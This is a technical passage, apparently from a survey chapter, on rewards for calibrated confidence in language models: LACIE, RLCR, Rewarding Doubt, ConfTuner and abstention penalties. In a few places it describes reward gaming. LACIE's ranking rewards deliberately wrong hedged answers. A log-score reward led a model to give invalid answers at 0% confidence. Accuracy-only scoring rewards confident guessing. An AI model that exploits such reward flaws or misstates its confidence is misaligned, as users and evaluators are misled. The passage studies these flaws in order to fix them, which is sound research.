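The reward models in the previous section scored an answer's quality and tone together, and they usually gave the confident version a higher score even when the answer was poor. Two methods from 2024 separate these judgments. A listener judges how sure an answer sounds, and a known correct answer determines whether that confidence earns a reward. In the first method the listener only accepts or rejects the answer, while in the second it gives a probability.

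### How LACIE builds its preferences

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, started with 10,000 trivia questions with known answers from TriviaQA. A speaker model, Mistral-7B, wrote ten responses to each question, each a sentence or two long, with instructions to show how confident it was. A listener model, also Mistral-7B, then gave a probability of accepting the answer in each response. The researchers prompted the listener to pretend it knew nothing about the world and to judge by the phrasing alone. They also replaced the answer in each response with a marker, because the listener otherwise accepted most answers it had written itself.

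An answer counted as accepted if the listener's probability was above 0.66, the median for the training data. The researchers then ranked the four possible outcomes:

| Rank | Answer | Listener |
|---|---|---|
| First (tied) | Right | Accepts |
| First (tied) | Wrong | Rejects |
| Third | Right | Rejects |
| Last | Wrong | Accepts |

Two of the four outcomes tie, which leaves five kinds of pair in which one answer beats the other. A confident wrong answer never wins in any of them. The researchers took 2,757 pairs of each kind, 13,785 in all, and used DPO to train Mistral-7B and two Llama 3 models on them.

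### Accept-or-reject payments fix one threshold

To find the confidence that earns the most, suppose each outcome has a payment. The speaker can sound confident, so that the listener accepts, or hedge, so that the listener rejects. If the answer has a chance p of being right, sounding confident pays more when

p × (right and accepted − right and rejected) > (1 − p) × (wrong and rejected − wrong and accepted).

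The four payments therefore determine a single threshold for p. In an invented example, the payments are 1 for accepting a right answer, 1 for rejecting a wrong answer, 0 for rejecting a right answer and −3 for accepting a wrong answer. The condition is then p > 4(1 − p), so the threshold is 80%.

| Chance of being right | 40% | 70% | 81% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payment for sounding confident | −1.40 | −0.20 | **0.24** | **0.96** |
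| Expected payment for hedging | **0.60** | **0.30** | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The speaker should hedge at 40% and 70% and sound confident at 81% and 99%. It has no reason to sound more confident at 99% than at 81%, or more doubtful at 40% than at 70%.

A less predictable listener doesn't supply the missing levels. If the listener's chance of accepting rises gradually with how sure the answer sounds, the speaker's expected reward is linear in that chance, so the speaker does best by making acceptance as likely or as unlikely as possible, much as under the linear rule.

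Honesty is always a best policy for the speaker only if the listener's threshold for accepting an answer matches the threshold set by the payments. Suppose the listener accepts anything stated at more than 66%, but the payments make acceptance better for the speaker only when its chance of being right is above 80%. A speaker with a 75% chance of being right does best if the listener rejects the answer, so it has to state 66% or less. Even when the thresholds match, every other statement on the same side of the threshold pays as well as the honest one, so the reward is proper but not strictly proper.

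LACIE ranks the outcomes without assigning them scores. The listener's verdict decides whether a wrong answer ranks first or last, and whether a right answer ranks first or third. Any scores that fit this ranking put the threshold above 50%, but it could be anywhere from there to 100%. The threshold also depends on the mix of training pairs. If a confident answer and a hedged answer to the same question each have an independent chance p of being right, the confident one wins with probability p², loses with probability 1 − p, and otherwise ties. It wins more often than it loses when p is above about 62%. Taking equal numbers of each kind of pair then raises or lowers this figure, depending on how common each kind was originally.

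The tie for first place also creates an incentive to give wrong answers deliberately. A speaker that did so in an unsure tone would get a top outcome every time, whereas an honest attempt at a difficult question might not. In one of the five kinds of pair, a wrong hedged answer even ranks above a right hedged one.

Many listeners with different thresholds could teach a full scale. Suppose a listener with threshold t accepts any answer stated above t, and the speaker then gains 1 − t if the answer is right and loses t if it is wrong. Averaged over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, the payments for stating q are

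f(q) = q − q²/2 and g(q) = −q²/2.

This is half the Brier score, plus half a point for a right answer, so it is strictly proper for stated confidence. Tan and colleagues build proper rewards from abstention thresholds in the same way.

### What LACIE changed

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested the speakers on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions, using the listener's probability of accepting an answer as the measure of confidence. As a control, they trained other copies on preference pairs with right answers ranked above wrong ones, regardless of the listener.

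| Model and training | AUROC | ECE | Accepted answers that were right | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 0.54 | 0.15 | 56% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, correctness only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 63% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B, LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 69% | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B, original | 0.53 | 0.27 | 58% | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B, correctness only | 0.65 | 0.21 | 78% | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B, LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 84% | 33% |

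Mistral's AUROC rose much more than its ECE fell. A threshold reward could well cause this, because it teaches a speaker to separate good answers from bad ones without teaching it how much more confident to sound about the good ones. Llama 3 70B improved substantially on both measures. The listener in this test was the same model that had supplied the training verdicts, so the speakers may partly have learned to suit that particular model.

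A small study with people addressed that concern. Five crowdworkers accepted or rejected the answers Mistral-7B gave to 100 questions before and after LACIE training. The researchers left out responses to questions the workers said they already knew the answers to.

| | Before LACIE | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

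People accepted about half as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. The instructions gave 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, −1 for accepting a wrong answer and −0.5 for rejecting a right one. Under that scoring, people would do best to accept only answers more than 57% likely to be right, but the instructions also told them to reject anything less than 50% likely, and their wages didn't depend on the score. The study's main results concern one yes-or-no decision per answer, so they can't show whether the model's wording distinguishes an answer that is 70% likely to be right from one that is 95% likely.

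The trained model's style fits the incentive to go to extremes. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered correctly with 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers warn that users may find this tone off-putting.

LACIE also made the models decline to answer more often, although no training example showed this. The choice of pairs may be one reason. In 8,271 pairs, the listener had accepted one answer and rejected the other, and in two thirds of these the rejected answer was marked as preferred. Most comparisons between a confident and a hedged answer therefore trained the speaker to sound less sure, and saying "I don't know" goes further in the same direction.

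The models mostly declined questions they would have got wrong. The original Mistral-7B got 33% of the declined questions right, compared with 62% of the rest. But the original Llama 3 70B got 47% of the questions that its LACIE version declined right, so declining them lost many correct answers. The chat version of Llama 3 70B declined only 5% of questions after LACIE, and its AUROC still rose from 0.61 to 0.70, so discrimination can improve without so many refusals.

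The training carried over to TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. An automated judge rated 27% of the original Mistral-7B's answers truthful, 39% after training on correctness alone and 55% after LACIE. The share it rated informative fell from 99% to 90%.

### A reader who states a probability

If the listener gives a probability, the reward can distinguish between many levels of confidence. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that help a reader forecast the answer to a related question. They start with a TriviaQA question, such as which classic book has a boy hiding in a ship's barrel of apples. Anthropic's Claude 2 turns this into a request for a paragraph on the subject, and Llama writes the paragraph. A reader then sees the question and the paragraph, lists the possible answers and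 gives each a probability. The reward is the log score of this forecast.

After training, the model's paragraph gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, and *Tom Sawyer* and any other book 5% each. The correct answer was *Treasure Island*, and a reader who takes these numbers literally gives it a probability of 75%, so the reward is ln 0.75 = −0.29. If *Oz* had been correct, the reward would have been ln 0.15 = −1.90.

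The model first had to learn to write such statements. For each of 10,000 requests, the researchers sampled eight paragraphs from Llama and had Claude combine them into one, basing the confidence expressed in each claim on how many of the eight contained it. They fine-tuned Llama on these summaries, then trained it with PPO to increase the reward on 40,000 more questions.

To keep costs down, Band and colleagues trained two small models to imitate Claude's forecasts during PPO. One extracts the possible answers from a paragraph, and the other gives each answer a probability. Because the second model rates each answer separately, its probabilities can add up to more than 1, and a paragraph could get a higher reward by making every answer seem likely. The reward therefore deducts λ times the gap between the total and 1. If the total were 1, for example, doubling every probability would add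 ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the reward but subtract λ. Band and colleagues prove that the reward is strictly proper for the forecast whenever λ is above 1, and they set λ to 5.

This deduction also discourages silence. If a paragraph contains no possible answer, the total is zero, so the paragraph loses the full 5 plus the log score's penalty for giving the correct answer no probability, which the researchers cap at about 9.2. A confidently wrong paragraph loses only about 9.2. Under LACIE's ranking, by contrast, a wrong answer that the listener rejects ties for first place.

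The table gives ECE for the reader's top answer, with accuracy in brackets. Claude was the reader except where noted in the table. For biographies, the figures cover every factual claim in the text.

| Test | Trained for correctness only | After the summaries | After the log-score reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.37 (63%) | 0.17 (61%) | 0.11 (65%) |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 0.40 (60%) | 0.16 (57%) | 0.12 (60%) |
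| *Jeopardy!* questions | 0.36 (64%) | 0.16 (62%) | 0.09 (66%) |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.44 (56%) | 0.31 (55%) | 0.21 (57%) |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.62 (38%) | 0.39 (39%) | 0.34 (39%) |
| Biographies | 0.60 (40%) | 0.30 (44%) | 0.27 (47%) |

The model trained only for correctness is easy to beat on calibration. It expresses no doubt, so the evaluation with Claude counts its confidence as 100%, and its ECE equals its error rate. Comparing the last two columns is more informative about the scoring rule. The log-score reward lowered ECE on all six tests without reducing accuracy, but on most of them the summaries had already produced the larger share of the improvement. GPT-4 reached an ECE of 0.12 on TriviaQA with no training, using only eight such summaries as examples in its prompt.

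Calibration remained poor on biomedical questions and biographies, which were furthest from the training questions. Some of the higher accuracy on biographies may come from vagueness. Band and colleagues say that models trained to express confidence make more claims that are correct but less precise.

### The writer's best wording depends on the reader

The log score is strictly proper for the reader's forecast, so the writer expects the highest score from the paragraph that brings that forecast closest to the writer's own beliefs. That paragraph may not state the writer's actual probabilities. Suppose the reader discounts what it reads, taking 90% as 80% and 80% as 70%. A writer who believes an answer has an 80% chance of being right then does best by writing "90%". The reader forecasts 80%, which matches the writer's belief, but anyone who took the text at face value would be overconfident.

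Band and colleagues define a model as calibrated only with respect to a particular reader. In their experiments, the reader during training was an imitation of Claude, so success with people depends on whether people read confidence statements as Claude does. On the final model's paragraphs, the correlation between people's reported confidence and Claude's was 0.63, compared with 0.89 between two people reading the same paragraph.

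The human results may also slightly overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose 15 annotators using paragraphs with unambiguous confidence statements, then dropped five whose answers had begun to disagree strongly with Claude's, so the remaining annotators were partly selected for resembling the simulated reader. The researchers also note that many of the model's statements are percentages, which leave little room for interpretation, and that ambiguous wording needs further study.

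### Which number does a word stand for?

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn 11 expressions of probability into numbers from 0 to 100. They compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave higher numbers to most of the others. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

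If the simulated reader were a model with that reading, a writer trained on the log score would learn to say "possible" for answers with an even chance of being right. People would then think those answers were probably wrong. Better optimisation would only reinforce this usage, because the reward would be strictly proper for the simulated reader's forecast.

Small models can be especially unreliable at interpreting expressions of uncertainty. Petridis and colleagues also asked each model to turn a number into a matching word, and later to turn that word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. Mistral-7B, from the same model family as LACIE's listener, missed by 27, which is slightly worse than the error of about 25 it would have had by always answering 50.

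Models don't necessarily use a word in line with its usual meaning either. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human readings of 115 expressions, then fitted a separate number to each expression according to how often a model's answers containing it were right. The fitting used the log score. These are some of the results for GPT-4o on science questions:

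| Expression | What people understand | What fits GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

Some of these figures probably rest on very few answers. A value of zero for "likely" is hard to explain otherwise, and the method pulls similar expressions towards each other to compensate for sparse data. Even so, on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, the fitted numbers distinguished GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones better than the human readings did, with an AUROC of about 0.6 compared with 0.41, which is worse than chance. A program could use the fitted numbers to decide which answers to trust, but a person reading "very likely" would take it to mean about 85%.

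A model can be given a probability and still choose an unsuitable phrase for it. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models samples of a predicted probability and had them choose from seven phrases running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually made the same choice when given the same input again, but stronger phrases didn't reliably go with higher probabilities. Stating the most likely value in the prompt didn't solve the problem, so the researchers attribute it to the choice of words.

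One remedy is to teach the model the meanings people give to hedges. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches hedges to levels of confidence using averages for 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite", taken from a review of human studies. It estimates the model's confidence in each claim by comparing the claim with the model's other answers to the same question. The wording therefore reflects how consistent the model is, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will still sound certain.

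In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) correct the confidence against known answers before choosing the words. They treat a hedge as a spread of the confidence levels that different readers might take it to mean. Their method estimates how sure an answer sounds, adjusts the average of that estimate to match past accuracy, looks up hedges with a similar average and spread, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. Calibration improved by up to 58% across five models and three sets of questions. Language models rather than people supplied the readings in their list of hedges, so the corrected wording could inherit biases like the one for "possible".

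The spread of readings also affects which word a proper reward favours. Suppose readers take a word to mean m on average, with variance v between them, and the answer has a chance p of being right. If each reader's forecast earns a Brier score, the average score is

−p(1 − p) − (m − p)² − v.

The writer loses points when readers' average interpretation of a word differs from the answer's chance of being right, and also when their interpretations vary. If that chance is 40%, "possible", read on average as 37%, is nearly right, but if readings typically vary by 20 points (a figure assumed for this example), it loses 0.03² + 0.20² = 0.041. "Even chance" loses only 0.10² = 0.01 if everyone reads it as 50%. Training with a varied group of readers would therefore favour "even chance" over "possible", and "40%" would score better still if readers took the number literally. With a single simulated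 reader whose interpretation never varies, the variance v is always zero, so the reward doesn't penalise words that people interpret differently.

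## Paying a scoring rule on checked answers: Rewarding Doubt and RLCR

When a model states its confidence as a number and the correct answer is known, a program can score that number directly, without an annotator choosing between answers or a listener interpreting the wording. Two methods from 2025 train models this way. Rewarding Doubt uses the log score, and RLCR uses the Brier score.

### What a right-or-wrong reward leaves out

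The usual reward on checkable questions is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This does not train stated confidence, and it favours guessing, because an answer with a 5% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA questions. They asked for its confidence only at test time, by adding an unfinished sentence to its answer that the model completed with a number. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the AUROC was 0.50 and the ECE was 0.37, the same scores a model with that accuracy would get by always saying 100%. On another test, the model named the wrong winner of an oceanography prize and stated a confidence of 100.

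*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for Qwen3-8B on five sets of mathematics problems. Training on right-or-wrong rewards raised accuracy from 46% to 57% and lowered ECE from 0.44 to 0.37, but AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53. Adding ECE to accuracy suggests that average stated confidence rose from about 90% to 95%, although the reward did not depend on it.

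### Rewarding Doubt

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained only the model's stated confidence. Llama 3 8B first answers a TriviaQA question. The answer is then added to the prompt, and the model rates how sure it is with a whole number from 0 to 10. A program marks the answer right if its words overlap enough with the reference, and PPO trains the model using only the log score of its confidence rating as the reward. Holding the answer fixed matters because a model that could also change its answer would get a perfect log score by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence.

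The reward treats 10 as 99.9% and 0 as 0.1% to avoid the log score's infinite penalty. This caps the penalty at 6.9, before the researchers rescale all rewards to lie between −1 and 1. Even with this cap, a model maximising the reward should say 10 only when its answer has more than about a 98% chance of being correct, and 9 when the chance is between about 85% and 98%. Under the Brier score, the threshold for switching from 9 to 10 would be lower, at 95%.

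| Method, tested on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, asked for its confidence | 0.35 | 0.59 | 63% |
| PPO-M | 0.33 | 0.53 | 57% |
| PPO-C | 0.36 | 0.54 | 53% |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.11 | 0.82 | 62% |
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.02 | 0.82 | 59% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.02 | 0.86 | 63% |

PPO-M and PPO-C, the two repairs based on preference data, hardly changed ECE here, while the log score nearly eliminated it without lowering accuracy. The classifier was as well calibrated as Rewarding Doubt, so the model already contained the information needed for calibration, and training taught it to use that information in its stated confidence.

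Other models did worse. After training, ECE was 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.09 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.13 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.15 for Qwen2.5-3B, though AUROC was at least 0.86 for all four.

Results on unfamiliar questions were mixed. On medical exam questions, the Llama 3 model trained on TriviaQA had an ECE of 0.11, down from 0.45. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE was 0.29, about the same as before training, and its accuracy was 72%. If the model had been overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence would have been the sum of these two figures, 101%, which is impossible. It must therefore have been underconfident about some of its answers, so training had at least partly changed the direction of the error.

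### RLCR and its theorem

Damani and colleagues wanted to train the answer and the confidence together. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), pays

1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²,

where q is the stated confidence and 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99 and a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81.

The paper's theorem shows that when a correctness bonus is added to a calibration penalty, the expected reward for any given answer is highest when the stated confidence q equals the chance p that the answer is right. Among answers stated with this honest confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. The model therefore has no incentive to prefer an answer it knows is wrong just because it can be perfectly calibrated about it.

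Both parts follow from a few lines of arithmetic. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is the penalty for misstating the chance, and it is zero when q = p. The remaining term, p², rises with p. If one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has 20%, stating those chances honestly earns 0.49 and 0.04 on average. Claiming certainty lowers these to 0.40 and −0.60. The best policy is therefore to give the 70% answer and state 70% confidence.

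The second part of the theorem requires a bounded penalty. At the same stated confidence q, the Brier score deducts at most 1 more from a right answer than from a wrong one, and the bonus of 1 offsets this difference. The log score has no such bound, so no fixed bonus is large enough. In a small prediction task, a model trained on the log-score version learned to give invalid answers with 0% confidence.

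### How RLCR did on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For many of the questions, they removed one or both of the passages needed for the answer. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its own uncertainty and then states a confidence. They trained it with GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They did not use a KL penalty, which would have kept the model close to its starting point.

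| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six unfamiliar datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

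On HotpotQA, RLCR removed almost all of the calibration error, and accuracy was about one point lower, which is within the margin of error. These test questions came with all the passages needed to answer them. On new questions with passages missing, as in the training data, accuracy was 44% and expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08.

On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's average ECE is 0.21, about half that of the original model, but the RLCR model is still far from calibrated. The results for individual datasets show why. The last column estimates the model's average confidence by assuming that it was overconfident on the three hardest datasets and underconfident on the two easiest.

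| Dataset | RLCR's accuracy | RLCR's ECE | ECE with a right-or-wrong reward | RLCR's average confidence (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.34 | 0.88 | 46% |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 42% | 0.16 | 0.60 | 58% |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.19 | 0.61 | 64% |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 55% to 67% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 66% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 61% |

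Accuracy ranges from 12% to 91%, while average confidence stays roughly between 46% and 67%. The model seems to have carried over the level of confidence that suited HotpotQA. Always saying 62%, its accuracy there, would have given an average ECE of about 0.24 on the six datasets, only slightly worse than the actual 0.21. Its average Brier deduction was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always saying 62%, so its stated confidence contains information about which answers are right. But that confidence adjusts too little when a whole dataset is harder or easier than the training questions.

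Damani and colleagues point out that the right-or-wrong model's low ECE on CommonsenseQA is a coincidence. The model nearly always states very high confidence, which is close to its accuracy of about 90% on that dataset.

A model's confidence can also be checked without an answer key. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences the model gives to different answers across repeated attempts should not add up to more than 100%. The RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded 100% on unfamiliar datasets.

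The ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA also depends on the model. With the same training, ECE was 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.23 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.38 and 0.36 under the right-or-wrong reward. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics problems, RLCR lowered ECE on similar problems from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy stayed at about 73%. A separate classifier matched that ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 compared with 0.67).

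Some of the improvement could have come from the written analysis of uncertainty rather than the scoring rule. Damani and colleagues tested this by adding the analysis to the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward and removing it from the RLCR model. ECE on HotpotQA was 0.34 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so most of the benefit came from the RLCR reward.

They also tried something close to Rewarding Doubt, taking the model already trained on right-or-wrong rewards and using a Brier reward to train only its analysis and confidence. ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. They suggest that the earlier training may make it harder for a model to learn confidence afterwards. Bani-Harouni and colleagues started from an ordinary chat model and reached a much higher AUROC, although on different questions.

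### ConfTuner scores every possible figure at once

Reinforcement learning samples a figure, scores it and adjusts. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the sampling. After the model has answered, they read off the probability it gives to each figure it could write next, from 0 to 100, and minimise

Σ (probability of writing i) × (outcome − i/100)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the Brier deduction the model would receive on average if it sampled a figure. For an answer with a 66.7% chance of being right, the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on 67. Li and colleagues prove this result in general and call such a loss proper for verbalised confidence.

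The method needs only 2,000 questions with one answer each, and training took four minutes on four GPUs. It gives the model the same incentive and the same average adjustment as reinforcement learning with a Brier reward, but without the sampling noise. As in reinforcement learning, confidence figures that the model almost never writes become more common only slowly.

Results varied by model. Average ECE over five datasets fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral 8B, and only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B. On HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, Qwen's ECE was still 0.42.

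The training also affected confidence expressed in words. Li and colleagues asked the trained Llama model to express its uncertainty without a number, and GPT-4o estimated the confidence that the wording conveyed. ECE was 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the untrained model. The result depends on GPT-4o's estimates, but it suggests that training numerical confidence with a scoring rule can also improve the calibration of ordinary hedges.

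### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that rewards like RLCR's limit accuracy. In their tests on mathematics problems, RLCR averaged 56.5% and their own method 60.8%. A model trained only on whether its answers were right scored 60.4%, or 57.4% when the prompt also asked for a confidence. RLCR lost accuracy on the hardest problems. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, it scored 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for the model trained only on correctness and asked for a confidence. On the easier MATH-500, RLCR scored 90.2% and that model 88.0%.

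They explain the loss with a proof that, in an overconfident model, changes that raise accuracy conflict with changes that improve calibration. The proof treats accuracy as a fixed target for calibration, so it omits the possibility that an overconfident model could also close the gap between confidence and accuracy by getting more answers right.

RLCR's formula suggests a different reason. At stated confidence q, a correct answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. At 90% confidence the difference is 1.8, so RLCR rewards accuracy more strongly than a right-or-wrong reward does. At 10% it is only 0.2. A model that honestly states low confidence on very hard problems therefore earns little extra reward for solving them, which fits the pattern of losses. However, GRPO usually rescales rewards within each group, which would offset some of this effect.

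Ma and colleagues' method gives the two parts of the output separate rewards. The reasoning and answer receive 1 or 0 for correctness. The confidence receives

−|stated confidence − target|,

and each reward adjusts only its own tokens. The target is half the outcome of this answer (1 or 0) and half the success rate of the eight answers sampled for the same question. When the researchers kept these targets but combined the training of the two parts, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.26, so the separation mattered.

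Absolute error against a single outcome is the linear rule. It does much less harm when the target is a success rate, because it rewards reporting the target's median, and the median of a success rate is close to the true chance of being right. If five of eight answers are right, −|q − 0.625| is highest when the reported confidence q is 62.5%, a sensible confidence for that question. The table gives the best report for a model that cannot tell which of its answers to a question are right, assuming that the group's success rate equals the chance of being right.

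| Chance of being right | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target is this answer's outcome | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Target is half outcome, half success rate | 10% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Target is the group's success rate | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The half-and-half target still rewards exaggeration, and the best report jumps from about 25% to about 75% as the chance passes 50%. Squared error would make the honest figure the best report in all three rows, because the target's average equals the chance. Ma and colleagues prove that a strictly proper rule would lead to calibrated confidence under their method, but absolute error is not strictly proper.

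The success rate had the best incentive of the targets in this table but gave the worst calibration in practice, with an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.14 for the outcome alone and 0.13 for the mixture. The success rate is the same for all eight answers, right or wrong, so the model learns how hard a question is but isn't rewarded for looking for mistakes in a particular answer. The mixture had only a slightly lower ECE than RLCR, which uses the outcome alone, and most of its benefit was in accuracy.

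### A penalty that rewards underconfidence

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) have the model state two confidences, one in its answer and one in its reasoning. They start with RLCR's reward and subtract a penalty, which is proportional to the squared difference between the two confidences when the answer is right, and to the squared confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

The extra deductions make the reward improper. The model can reduce the second deduction by stating low confidence in its reasoning, and it must then lower its confidence in the answer to keep the two close. If both multiples are 1 (a value chosen for illustration), the best stated confidence in an answer with chance p is

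p / (1 + p(1 − p)).

This gives 58% for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and 83% for one with a 90% chance. Smaller multiples reduce the understatement but never remove it.

Models are usually overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so a reward that favours understatement can improve their ECE there. With such a reward, Qwen2.5-7B had an average ECE of 0.16 on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.20 under RLCR. Its AUROC was 0.54 under both, so it was less overconfident but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Qwen3-8B improved on both measures, with ECE falling from 0.22 to 0.17 and AUROC rising from 0.66 to 0.69.

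### Several answers and several steps

A scoring rule can also apply to each item in a list. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama on questions with many right answers and had it state a confidence for each answer it listed. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.08, although only a quarter of the listed answers were right.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to sets of answers. The reward is the number of right answers in the set minus the average squared gap between each answer's confidence and its outcome. A model shown a patient's symptoms might list tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. Honest confidence still earns the most for each answer, and likelier answers still earn more. If a question has only one right answer, the format requires the confidences to add up to no more than 100%.

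On a medical dataset, this training produced 0.77 correct diagnoses per set of three, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But the first diagnosis in the set was right less often, 43% of the time compared with 55%.

Confidence in each sentence or step of an argument is harder to train because an answer key usually covers only the conclusion. Lee and Lee score confidence in the reasoning by whether the final answer is right, so sound reasoning with a slip at the end loses reward, while faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer does not. They also tested a method by Wu and colleagues that combines confidences stated throughout the reasoning, but it has the same limitation if only the final answer can be checked.

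### What counts as a checkable answer

All these methods need questions with known answers and a reliable way to check the model's answers against them. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, because errors by the checking program could make training unstable.

Even for short factual answers, the program may not measure what a reader means by "right". For HotpotQA, it requires the answer to match the reference exactly. One question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the reference is "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. Many readers would accept that answer, but the program marks it wrong. The reward is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the chance of matching the reference, which can be well below the chance that a reader would call the answer right.

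## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for abstaining

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else gives it no reason to abstain, and most benchmarks developers use to compare models score answers this way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this scoring helps explain why models still confidently state falsehoods. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question.

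### Why guessing wins

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking a widely used chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday and getting three different dates, all wrong. Abstaining is never the best response, because even a random date has some chance of being marked right and an abstention has none. Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

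Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score if wrong answers cost nothing | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Score if wrong answers cost 1 point | −0.05 | −0.56 |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. o4-mini's original lead therefore came from guessing more often.

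Kalai and colleagues trace the need to guess to pre-training. They prove that a model whose token probabilities are calibrated, in a weak sense, must make errors on facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that avoids such errors must therefore have poorly calibrated token probabilities. This is another reason not to treat the GPT-4 graphs as proof of a fault.

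### An announced threshold

The team's preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), proposes adding a sentence to each question. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). An answer with a chance p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

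which is positive only when p is above t.

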